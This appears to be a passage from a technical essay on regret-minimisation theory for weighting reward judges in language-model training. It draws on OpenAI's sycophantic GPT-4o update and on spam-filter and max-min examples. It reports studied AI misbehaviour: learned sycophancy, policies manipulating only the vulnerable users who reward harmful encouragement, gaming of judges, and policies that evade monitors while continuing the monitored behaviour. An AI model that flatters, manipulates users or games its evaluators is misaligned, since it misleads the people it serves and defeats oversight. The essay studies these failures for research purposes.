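The live comparisons (A/B tests) looked good too. OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small share of users and tracks their thumbs ratings, their preferences between two responses and how much they use the product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*, report that the company compared a handful of candidates this way, and that users preferred the responses of one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

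Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the journalists that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

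Choosing HH was a form of best-of-K selection in which users judged whole models instead of responses. It was a poor check on a model trained on thumbs ratings, because if users overrate flattery when they supply the training signal, they will probably overrate it in the live test too. In OpenAI's account, the expert testers were the only evaluators who disliked the change and whose judgment did not depend on user approval, but they had no power to stop the launch.

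OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative or the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, try an opt-in trial phase for some models, and list known limitations with each update. In the April post, it had already promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

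### What remains uncertain

OpenAI's account of the new signal, the test results and the dates is a record of what it did, but its explanation of the cause is much more tentative. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part", and it said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. None of these accounts describes the obvious experiment of retraining the same model without the thumbs signal and leaving everything else unchanged.

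It is also unclear how OpenAI used thumbs ratings before the update. The April post says OpenAI already used them to teach its models, while the May post describes an additional reward signal. Perhaps the ratings had previously entered training less directly.

The public accounts do not give the weights before or after the update, the number of signals, what the primary signal measured, or how OpenAI turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a score. Even with the weights, we could conclude little without knowing the spread of each signal's scores. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and scores the candid response 0.1 higher, while the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2 and scores the flattering response 0.5 higher. The weighted differences are 0.08 and 0.10, so the flattering response gets the higher total even though the primary signal has four times the weight.

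### Low regret and growing flattery

Would an algorithm that adjusted the weights after every round have done better? If it had learned from user ratings, probably not. Consider a policy that can write two kinds of response and two judges that score them:

| | Candid response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Score from the quality judge | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Users' average rating | 0.6 | 0.9 |
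| Score from the approval judge | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Each judge measures its target without error. The learner starts with equal weights and runs exponential weights with a learning rate of 1/2. Each judge's loss is the squared difference between its score and the users' average rating. The policy always outputs the response with the higher weighted score.

At first the candid response scores higher than the flattering one, 0.7 to 0.6. But users rate it at only 0.6, so the quality judge has a loss of 0.04 in every round, while the approval judge has none. After 26 rounds the approval judge has about 63% of the weight, enough to put the flattering response ahead. From then on the quality judge's loss is 0.36 per round, nine times as much as before, and its weight soon becomes negligible.

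Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's regret in predicting ratings is about 0.4, within the bound of 2 ln 2, or 1.4. Its regret measured against true quality is about 3,590, because it keeps predicting 0.9 for responses whose true quality is 0.3, while the quality judge makes no error. The theorem holds in this example, but for the wrong loss, as it would with LASeR's training loss. The weights begin to shift while the policy is still candid, and the policy's response to the new weights then speeds up the shift.

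The algorithm would work if the losses came from people who assessed quality and whom the policy wasn't optimized to please, even if they labelled only a random sample of responses. OpenAI's expert testers could in principle have supplied such labels, although judging the value of advice takes more than a quick look at a conversation.

### How much users favour agreement

The example assumes that users prefer flattery by a wide margin. The real preference is weaker on average but strong in some places.

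In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants read an AI response to a hypothetical interpersonal dilemma. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. After the live chats, those who had talked to the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

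Ordinary preference data show less of this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people preferred the more validating of two responses, minus how often they preferred the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But for invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses to their own prompts, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators from five countries to study diverse values.

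This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, as with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A user who has a mistaken belief when writing the prompt is likely to still hold it when rating the response. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove the conjecture.

Reward models can learn the bias from such data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching a user's views was one of the features that best predicted human preferences. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer and, for each prompt, had public reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. As K grew, best-of-K selection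 made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since provided better evidence on memory. When they placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so the effect of ChatGPT's real memory in April 2025 may have been quite different.

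### Training on users' reactions

Meta has published the kind of figures that are missing for GPT-4o. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicted whether a user would respond to a message with a heart emoji. Before it was used in training, the reward model seemed to predict hearts well. Across ten earlier model versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model, varying only the reward weight on hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

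| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the policy learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye in every turn. This version would have won a live test that counted only hearts.

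Asking users for ratings later can help. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. The first learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the second from ratings given once the customer knew how the purchase had turned out. They then tested both assistants with 200 people. Immediate satisfaction was practically the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first assistant and 3.69 for the second. After buyers found out whether the product met their needs, they rated the first assistant 2.65 and the second 3.71. 64% of the first assistant's buyers wanted to return their purchase, compared with 23% of the second's. An A/B test based on immediate ratings would not have shown this difference.

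This supports OpenAI's plan to look at long-term satisfaction, at least where users eventually discover the truth, but they may not. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, found cases in which people adopted false beliefs that the model validated, then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. Most of these people expressed continued belief rather than regret. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in only about one conversation in 2,000, so such cases would barely change average ratings even if everyone involved were unhappy.

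A policy might also learn to flatter only the users who reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users of a therapy chatbot. Only 2% of these users rewarded harmful encouragement, but the policy learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged them while treating everyone else appropriately. It scored no differently from the original model on standard sycophancy tests. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests could miss this behaviour if they only use typical users.

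Williams and colleagues also tried using a language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in a task where the booking tool failed, the policy adapted to the judge. It learned to talk users out of booking instead of falsely telling them that their booking had succeeded, as it had without the judge.

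## Spammers who adapt to the filter: regret when the opponent reacts

External regret doesn't account for how the policy would have written different responses for a different judge. Spam filters have the same problem, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past whichever filter is running. Stackelberg regret and policy regret both allow for this reaction. How low a learner can keep them depends largely on how much the opponent remembers.

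### Two filters and four kinds of message

*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) gives a small example with two filters, h and h′. Senders know which filter is running and can alter a message slightly before sending it. Both spammers and legitimate senders do this to stay out of the spam folder.

| Message | Share | When h is running | When h′ is running |
|---|---|---|---|
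| Spam, type 1 | 5% | Gets through after a small change | Gets through after a small change |
| Spam, type 2 | 15% | Gets through unchanged | Gets through after a small change |
| Legitimate, type 1 | 5% | Gets through unchanged | Blocked, even after a small change |
| Legitimate, type 2 | 75% | Gets through after a small change | Gets through unchanged |

Filter h lets all the spam through, so it errs on 20% of messages. Filter h′ also lets all the spam through and blocks some legitimate mail, so it errs on 25%, which makes h the better choice.

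An engineer who compares the filters on incoming mail will conclude the opposite, because h′ looks better whichever filter is running. While h is running, spammers fit their messages to h, and h′ would catch all of them. On this mail, h′ would err on 5% of messages and h errs on 20%. While h′ is running, most legitimate senders have no reason to make the small change that h requires, so h would block their mail. It would also miss the second type of spam. On this mail, h would err on 90% of messages and h′ errs on 25%.

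### Stackelberg regret

Write aₜ for the learner's choice in round t, rₜ(a) for what the opponent produces in that round if the learner chooses a, and ℓ(a, r) for the loss of choice a on response r. External regret is

Σₜ ℓ(aₜ, rₜ(aₜ)) − minₐ Σₜ ℓ(a, rₜ(aₜ))

and Stackelberg regret is

Σₜ ℓ(aₜ, rₜ(aₜ)) − minₐ Σₜ ℓ(a, rₜ(a))

External regret and Stackelberg regret differ only in the last term. External regret scores every alternative against the opponent's responses to the learner's actual choices, while Stackelberg regret scores each alternative against the responses it would have provoked. Stackelberg regret is named after an economist who studied markets in which one firm commits first and the others react.

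If the learner runs h in a share q of T rounds and h′ in the rest, its expected loss is (0.20q + 0.25(1−q))T. On the same messages, h′ alone would have lost (0.05q + 0.25(1−q))T, and h alone would have lost more, so external regret is 0.15qT. Stackelberg regret is 0.05(1−q)T, because running h in every round would have led to a loss of 0.20T.

The learner needs q close to 0 for low external regret but close to 1 for low Stackelberg regret. Over 10,000 rounds, at least one of the two regrets is 375 or more, whatever the learner does. Chen and colleagues use this example to prove that the two kinds of regret can be incompatible. In some problems, every sequence of choices whose external regret grows more slowly than T has Stackelberg regret proportional to T, and vice versa.

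Exponential weights would settle on the wrong filter here. If the algorithm tested both filters on each round's mail, with its learning rate set for 10,000 rounds, it would put about 99% of the weight on h′ after roughly 350 rounds. Its external regret would stay low, but it would make nearly 500 more errors than h would have made.

The bandit algorithm Exp3 would do better in this case. It updates its estimate for a filter only from rounds in which that filter was running, so its estimate for h comes from messages written for h. Exponential weights also uses feedback on filters that were not running, which is misleading here. Because senders react only to the current filter, each filter's loss in a round does not depend on the learner's earlier choices. The bandit bound √(2TN ln N) therefore limits Stackelberg regret to about 167 over 10,000 rounds.

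### When external regret is still a good guide

Chen and colleagues also describe problems where low external regret is enough. In a purely adversarial problem, the response to a choice always hurts that choice at least as much as a response to any other choice would. In symbols,

ℓ(a, rₜ(aₜ)) ≤ ℓ(a, rₜ(a))

In that case, an alternative filter scores at least as well on the messages that actually arrived as it would have in use. A learner that nearly matches this score also does nearly as well as the alternative would have done, so Stackelberg regret is at most external regret.

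Reward models seem to partly fit this condition. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, a reward model tended to overrate a response most when that model had selected it.

But a policy can also adapt in harmless ways, as most legitimate senders do. Suppose one grader reads only the last line of an answer and another reads only the text inside a box. A policy trained with the first grader will learn to put its answer on the last line, and the second grader will mark most of these answers wrong. If the developer had used the second grader instead, the policy would have learned to use the box, and that grader might have been more accurate than the first. In such cases the condition fails, and the developer can have low external regret even though another grader would have been a better choice.

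### Opponents that remember

Stackelberg regret assumes that the opponent reacts only to the learner's current choice. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, allow it to react to all earlier choices as well. Write fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the loss in round t after the learner has made the choices x₁ to xₜ. Policy regret is

Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min_y Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

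where y is a single choice repeated from the first round. (The "policy" in the name is the learner's plan, not the model that a developer trains.) External regret uses fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) in the second sum instead. Arora and colleagues call this a peculiar benchmark, because the opponent reacts to the learner's real choices while the learner "somehow manages to secretly play" something else.

They also point out that a learner can lower its external regret by making the alternatives look bad. Suppose that relying on judge 2 leads the policy to write responses on which every judge is as wrong as possible. A learner that always relies on judge 2 then has almost no external regret, because the other judges would have been just as wrong on those responses, but its policy regret may be very large.

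No learner can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than T if the opponent's memory is unlimited. The proof needs only one bad first step. With N judges, the learner's most likely first choice, y, has a probability p of at least 1/N. Let the opponent behave as follows:

- In round 1, no judge has any loss.
- From round 2 on, every judge has a loss of 1 in every round if the learner's first choice was y, and no loss otherwise.

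The learner's expected loss is p(T−1). Always using any other judge would have given zero loss, so policy regret is at least (T−1)/N, or about 2,500 for four judges and 10,000 rounds. The learner's choices after round 1 don't affect its loss. External regret is zero throughout, because all the judges have the same loss in each round.

An opponent with a longer memory can also exploit a particular algorithm. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that runs its own copy of Exp3 and gives each choice a loss equal to the probability the copy currently assigns it. This pushes Exp3 towards choosing evenly, so with four judges it loses about 0.25 per round. A learner that stuck to one judge would lose very little in the long run, because the opponent's copy of Exp3 would soon give that judge a low probability.

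Even a memory of two rounds can make policy regret and external regret incompatible, as Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) show in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*. Their example uses gains instead of losses:

- If the learner's last two choices differ from each other, it gains 0.
- If they are the same and it repeats that choice, it gains 0.5.
- If they are the same and it now switches, it gains 1.

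The best plan is to make the same choice in every round, which gains about 0.5 per round. This plan has almost no policy regret, but its external regret is about 0.5 per round, because switching in any single round would have gained 1. A learner that alternates between two choices gains almost nothing, yet has almost no external regret, because no single change would have helped.

Something similar could happen with judges. A policy that has learned to exploit one judge may do badly when the developer suddenly switches to another, and the switch may reveal real faults in the policy. Calculating external regret would mean counting the second judge's advantage in every round, although that advantage would probably shrink once the policy adapted.

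### Holding each choice for a block of rounds

Low policy regret is possible if the opponent's memory is limited. Suppose the loss in a round depends on the learner's current choice and the previous m choices, but no earlier ones. Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks of length τ, where τ is greater than m. A bandit algorithm makes one choice for each block, keeps it for all τ rounds, and then receives the block's average loss as feedback.

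After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the learner's current choice, so the loss is what it would have been if the learner had made that choice from the beginning. The block's average loss is therefore a nearly correct estimate of how well the learner would do by always making that choice, which a single round cannot provide.

If the bandit algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the block version is at most

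τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the bandit algorithm's regret over T/τ blocks, multiplied by τ because every mistake lasts for a whole block. The second term assumes the largest possible error in the first m rounds of each block, when the opponent still remembers choices from earlier blocks. The last term covers an incomplete block at the end.

For Exp3, the first term is √(2N ln N) × √(Tτ), which grows with the block length τ, while Tm/τ shrinks. The best block length is proportional to T^(1/3), which gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3). The table shows the bounds for four judges, with the block length chosen for each case.

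| Opponent's memory (rounds) | Block length, 10,000 rounds | Regret per round | Block length, 1,000,000 rounds | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.20 | 71 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 71 | 0.43 | 330 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 330 | 0.94 | 1,534 | 0.20 |

The ordinary bandit bound on regret over 10,000 rounds is 0.03 per round against an opponent without memory. If the opponent remembers 100 rounds, the bound rises to 0.94, which is almost useless because the largest possible loss is 1. Longer training lowers the bound slowly if the opponent's memory stays fixed. The bound per round depends on the ratio of memory to training length, so it stays the same if the opponent always remembers 1% of the run.

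Arora and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could beat T^(2/3). *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that in general none can. The paper first considers a bandit problem with two choices, where each switch adds 1 to the learner's loss. The losses of both choices drift up and down together, and one choice is always better by T^(−1/3). A learner that stays with one choice sees only the drift, so it has to switch back and forth to find out which is better. The gap is so small that this takes about T^(2/3) switches, which add about T^(2/3) to its loss. A learner that switches much less often cannot reliably identify the better choice, and its loss from the gap is also of order T^(2/3).

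The paper then proves a lower bound of the same order for an opponent with a memory of two rounds, even if the learner sees the loss of every choice in every round. If switching costs are the only complication, a learner with full feedback can still achieve √T regret. Running the whole pool of judges on every response therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it shows how another judge would have scored the current response, but not what the policy would have written after long training with that judge.

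A learner can do better if the opponent reacts in a predictable way. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves a policy regret bound of order √T when the opponent reacts to the learner's last m strategies according to a fixed, smooth rule from a known class of models. The learner fits models of the opponent and the environment to all its past data, then adopts the strategy that looks best under the most favourable model still consistent with that data.

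Arora's algorithm holds each strategy for a long stretch and discards the first m−1 episodes of each stretch, when the opponent is still adjusting. It ends the stretch early if new data contradict the model it used to choose the strategy. Without this test, a badly informed choice could last for much of the run. The result is statistical, and the algorithm may be impractical because finding the best strategy can take an infeasible amount of computation.

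### How long a trained policy remembers

None of these results is about language models, so applying them to a policy in training is an inference. By analogy, a policy seems to have a very long memory, because its parameters retain what it learned from every judge it has trained with. If it learned to flatter during the first 1,000 steps, it may still flatter after the developer switches to a judge that penalizes flattery. Judges chosen early can therefore affect the losses of all later judges, as in the proof about unlimited memory, though probably less drastically.

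A developer could limit this memory by resetting the policy to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of its parameters, at the start of each block. The developer would also have to reset the optimiser's stored averages and remove any training data generated by earlier versions of the policy, since that data could pass on what they had learned.

In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) find a comparable loophole. They prove that regret can grow more slowly than T only if the opponents' recall is imperfect. But limiting players' memory to the last few rounds may not be enough, because players can encode older information in their actions and read it back later. Liu and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition, that the influence of earlier rounds fades exponentially.

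Resets make the guarantee easier to apply, but they require a lot of training. Each block has to be long enough for the policy to find the judge's weaknesses. The self-judging policy of Rentschler and Roberts improved greatly before its accuracy collapsed, so a short block would have made that judge look excellent. Each block may therefore have to be a complete training run. With four judges, the bandit bound on the average loss per run is √(2 × 4 × ln 4 / J) after J runs. The bound is 0.33 after 100 runs and would take about 4,400 runs to fall to 0.05.

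The developer could use far fewer resources by training the policy once with each of the four judges and then measuring the true quality of the four results. A thousand labelled responses from each policy would estimate its average quality with a standard error of at most 0.016. This directly compares the outcomes of committing to each judge, as Stackelberg regret does. The method lacks a worst-case guarantee because it assumes that the next run will turn out like the test run. That assumption is far more reasonable for training runs than for spammers, provided the prompts, the starting model and the length of training stay the same. Each weighting of the judges that the developer wants to consider would need its own run.

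Memory might also fade without a reset. In idealised training with a KL penalty, the final policy depends only on the current reward and the starting model, so earlier judges eventually stop mattering. In practice this could take a long time, because if the policy almost never writes a certain kind of good response any more, training can rarely reward it.

Arora extends the √T result to opponents whose memory fades by a constant factor γ per round, by waiting about ln(2T)/(1−γ) rounds after each change of strategy. Over 10,000 rounds, the wait is about 100 rounds if 90% of the memory survives each round, 991 if 99% survives, and 9,904 if 99.9% survives, in which case the first wait would take up almost the whole run.

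Developers could measure how quickly an earlier judge's influence fades by training two copies of a policy with different judges, switching both to the same judge, and counting the steps until the copies behave alike. If this took a small part of a normal run, block updates without resets might be enough.

More hopefully, "Policy Regret in Repeated Games" (2018) shows that the conflict between external and policy regret disappears when both players use stable learning algorithms, meaning that their behaviour would barely change if the opponent had made a few different moves. Exp3 and multiplicative weights are both stable, and a policy that trains in small steps might be too. But the comparison changes only the learner's last m choices, and m must be much smaller than √T, where T is the number of rounds, so over 10,000 rounds it covers far fewer than 100 choices. The result can show that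 briefly switching judges would have made little difference, but not what would have happened if the developer had used another judge from the start.

### What algorithms for Stackelberg regret need

Exp3 can keep Stackelberg regret low when the learner has a few fixed choices and the opponent has no memory. But its regret bound grows with the number of choices, and a developer who mixes judges can choose from infinitely many weightings. Spam filters have the same problem, because small changes to a filter's parameters produce endless variants.

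Chen and colleagues' Grinder algorithm deals with this by using a single altered message to evaluate many filters. It treats each message as a point in a feature space and assumes that senders can move a message by at most a known distance δ. The message that arrives is therefore within δ of the original, and within 2δ of whatever the sender would have written for another filter. If that filter gives the same verdict everywhere within 2δ of the message that arrived, the learner knows what its verdict would have been without seeing the original.

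The learner can then update all such filters at once. Stackelberg regret grows roughly with √T, times a factor that depends on how finely the algorithm must divide the space of filters. Chen and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, Grinder beat Exp3, but it did worse as δ increased and the learner could infer less about other filters from each message.

Running Grinder requires knowing δ and whether each message was really spam. The algorithm also relies on an oracle, a separate procedure that supplies the probability of getting feedback on each group of filters. It must also compute the volumes of regions in a high-dimensional space, which is so hard in general that Chen and colleagues present the algorithm mainly as a result about information.

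The distance limit is probably the biggest obstacle for language models. A policy can respond to a new judge by changing its style, length and approach. If δ has to be large enough to cover all these changes, the learner can infer almost nothing from a response written for one judge about what the policy would have written for another, and must again try the judges one at a time. A KL penalty doesn't solve this, because it limits the average change in the policy's probabilities, not the difference between two individual responses.

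The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) describes other algorithms that make different assumptions. Some need the learner's loss to be convex in the filter's parameters even after senders react. The Strategic Perceptron makes a limited number of mistakes without knowing how hard it is for senders to alter messages, but only if a clear gap separates spam from legitimate mail before senders alter their messages. A third approach uses a graph of the possible alterations, and its limit on mistakes grows with the number of alterations available for each message. Many of the algorithms also require senders to choose the best possible alteration. Podimata cites work by Jagadeesan and colleagues showing that standard methods can break down when senders don't.

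A policy in training doesn't respond perfectly either. Two runs with the same judge can find different weaknesses, and a run that stops early may find none. Feedback is another problem. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026), the learner observes at least its opponent's response and can calculate its own gain from that. A developer also sees the policy's responses but needs true labels to calculate the judges' losses, as with exponential weights.

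The usual theory also assumes short-sighted opponents. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) explicitly assumes that each opponent does what is best for it in the current round and ignores later rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single responses roughly satisfies this, because each training step rewards the policy for its current score, not for influencing which judge the developer will use next. Low external regret does not prevent a far-sighted opponent from steering the learner's weights over time, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026).

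Finally, these algorithms assume that altering a message doesn't change what it is, so spam remains spam. This fits a policy that learns to evade a monitor while continuing the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch, as some have done in experiments, but not a policy that responds to a judge by solving more problems, which is the purpose of training. The survey covers separate models in which people can respond to a decision rule either by gaming it or by really improving, like students who study harder for an admissions test. Podimata cites a result by Miller and colleagues that designing rules to encourage only real improvement is equivalent to working out which features cause the outcome. For a judge of essays, that would mean knowing which features make an essay better and which merely tend to appear in good ones.

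## Training the policy against the judge that scores it lowest

In the spam example, external regret pointed to the wrong filter because senders reacted to whichever filter was running. A policy's reactions don't cause this problem when its objective is the exact opposite of the one used to set the judges' weights. Suppose the developer keeps shifting weight towards the judges that give the policy low scores, while training the policy to raise its weighted score. The training run is then a zero-sum game, because the weights are adjusted to lower the same score that the policy is trained to raise.

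Exponential weights can run in this game without labels for the true quality of responses. It uses the score each judge gives the policy as that judge's loss, so it shifts weight toward the judges that give low scores.

### The minimax argument

Write Rᵢ(π) for the average score that judge i gives to the responses of policy π, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under weights w, the policy's weighted score is

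u(w, π) = Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ(π)

The max-min value v is the highest average score that a policy can reach with all the judges at once:

v = max over π of minᵢ Rᵢ(π)

A "policy" here can also be a mixture that picks one of several policies at random for each prompt. The mixture's average score is the average of those policies' scores.

Let ε_w be the weights' external regret per round after T rounds, and ε_π the policy's. Let π̄ be the even mixture of all T policies from the run, and w̄ the average of the weights. The weights' regret compares them with the judge that scored the policy lowest over the whole run, so

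minᵢ Rᵢ(π̄) ≥ (1/T) Σₜ u(wₜ, πₜ) − ε_w

The policy's regret compares it with the one policy that would have scored highest under the weights that actually occurred:

(1/T) Σₜ u(wₜ, πₜ) ≥ max over π of u(w̄, π) − ε_π

A weighted average is never below the lowest of its terms, so the policy that attains v scores at least v under w̄. Combining the three facts gives

minᵢ Rᵢ(π̄) ≥ v − ε_w − ε_π

So the average play falls short of the best achievable result by at most the sum of the two average regrets. Freund and Schapire's *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996) uses an argument of this kind to prove von Neumann's minimax theorem, which states that moving second brings no advantage in a zero-sum game. In their version, one player responds perfectly in every round, so only the other player's regret remains. Their *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) develops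 the same approach.

With four judges and 10,000 rounds, exponential weights keeps ε_w below about 0.008. If the policy's average regret is 0.05, the lowest of the four average scores is within 0.058 of the best that any policy could achieve.

The first inequality also limits what a strategic policy can gain. No mixture has a lowest score above v, so the policy's average weighted score is at most v + ε_w, even if it plans thousands of rounds ahead. If the developer had committed to any fixed weights, a policy that responded optimally would have scored at least v. The weights' Stackelberg regret is therefore at most ε_w per round.

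The weak point is ε_π, because no general regret bound exists for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A developer can roughly estimate the gap by training a fresh policy against the average weights w̄. If the fresh policy scores 0.71 under w̄ and the lowest score of the mixture π̄ is 0.66, then v lies between 0.66 and 0.71, provided that the fresh policy is the best one for w̄.

The guarantee also covers the mixture of policies from the whole run, not the last policy. In rock, paper, scissors, two learners can cycle through the moves forever. Their moves average out to a third each, which is optimal, but an opponent who knows the latest move can beat it. For the guarantee to apply, the developer would have to save copies of the policy throughout the run and pick one at random for each prompt.

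### Max-min training for groups of people

Researchers have mostly trained policies against the judge that scores them lowest to serve groups of people with conflicting preferences, with each judge representing one group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a single reward model averages everyone's preferences and so neglects minorities. When one group had ten times as many users as the other, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's only 42%.

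The method first sorts users into groups. It assigns each user to the reward model that best explains the user's choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned users, and repeats. Each step of policy training then computes the policy's average score under every reward model and trains the policy on the reward model with the lowest average. Because the algorithm picks the group after computing the scores, the weights have no regret, apart from measurement error, and the gap to v comes from the policy's regret alone.

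The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter policy beat its starting model. GPT-4 simulated three pairs of user groups with different tastes.

| Training | Pair 1, A | Pair 1, B | Pair 2, A | Pair 2, B | Pair 3, A | Pair 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
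| Single reward model, A ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

Max-min training raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the last row, without lowering the majority's. MaxMin-RLHF had learned its reward models from equal numbers of users, so much of this gain may come from balanced data. The middle row is therefore the fairer comparison, and there the average gain is about 3 points. The test had only 50 prompts, which gives a single win rate a standard error of about 7 points.

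Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, play the game without reward models. The policy trains directly on each group's preference pairs, and a multiplicative-weights update shifts emphasis to the groups with high accumulated training loss. If the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is when only the last layer of the network changes, then after T steps the worst group's loss exceeds the best possible by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T. This bound applies to the parameters averaged over the run, but the algorithm returns the final parameters.

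Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey questions with answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the small model Gemma-2B. The weights moved towards the two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst at the start. The worst-off country had a lower loss and higher accuracy than under ordinary training. They warn that training for the worst case can lower average performance, and that the method helps little when the groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

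This rule is almost the reverse of LASeR's, which favours reward models whose rankings the policy fits easily, so the two fail in different ways. If one group's labels were random, no policy could get the expected loss on that group below ln 2 (about 0.69). The max-min rule would therefore give that group more and more weight, whereas LASeR would shift away from it.

Later work has reduced the compute needed for max-min training. *MPO* (2025) points out that MaxMin-RLHF is ordinary weighted-sum training with the weights chosen to minimise the result, and that it tends to be unstable and compute-intensive. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining the model. For each block of text, its method generates several candidates, predicts how each would score on every objective, and finds the worst-case weights with multiplicative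 updates. It then keeps the candidate with the highest weighted score. In tests with up to ten objectives, the lowest-scoring objective did better under this method than under the methods it was compared with.

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) sets a target for the policy: its average reward, less a KL penalty, should be at least c on every objective. Each step then needs only a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights given by the direction from the current averages to the target. The developer has to guess c, but with m objectives, the gap between the worst objective's value and the max-min value is at most (√m + 1) times the error in that guess. With four objectives, an error of 0.01 therefore leaves a gap of at most 0.03.

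### Lowest average score or lowest score per response

All these methods work on average scores. The minimum rule in reward model ensembles instead takes the lowest score for each response separately, and the difference can decide whether training rewards honesty. Take two judges and three possible responses:

| Response | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
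| Flawed, type 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Flawed, type 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

A policy that writes the two flawed responses equally often averages 0.7 with each judge, so it scores higher than an honest policy under max-min training. Under the minimum rule, each flawed response gets 0.4, so the honest policy scores higher.

In the game, the honest response never has the highest weighted score, because one of the flawed responses always scores at least 0.7, whatever the weights are. A policy that always writes the top-scoring response therefore switches between the flaws as the weights change. Over 10,000 rounds, its average score with each judge is at least 0.694, as the theorem guarantees, but any single saved copy of the policy scores only 0.4 with one of the judges.

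A KL penalty slows this but doesn't reverse it. If 20% of the starting model's responses are flawed, split equally among the types of flaw, training at a strength of β = 10 raises the flawed share to about 40%.

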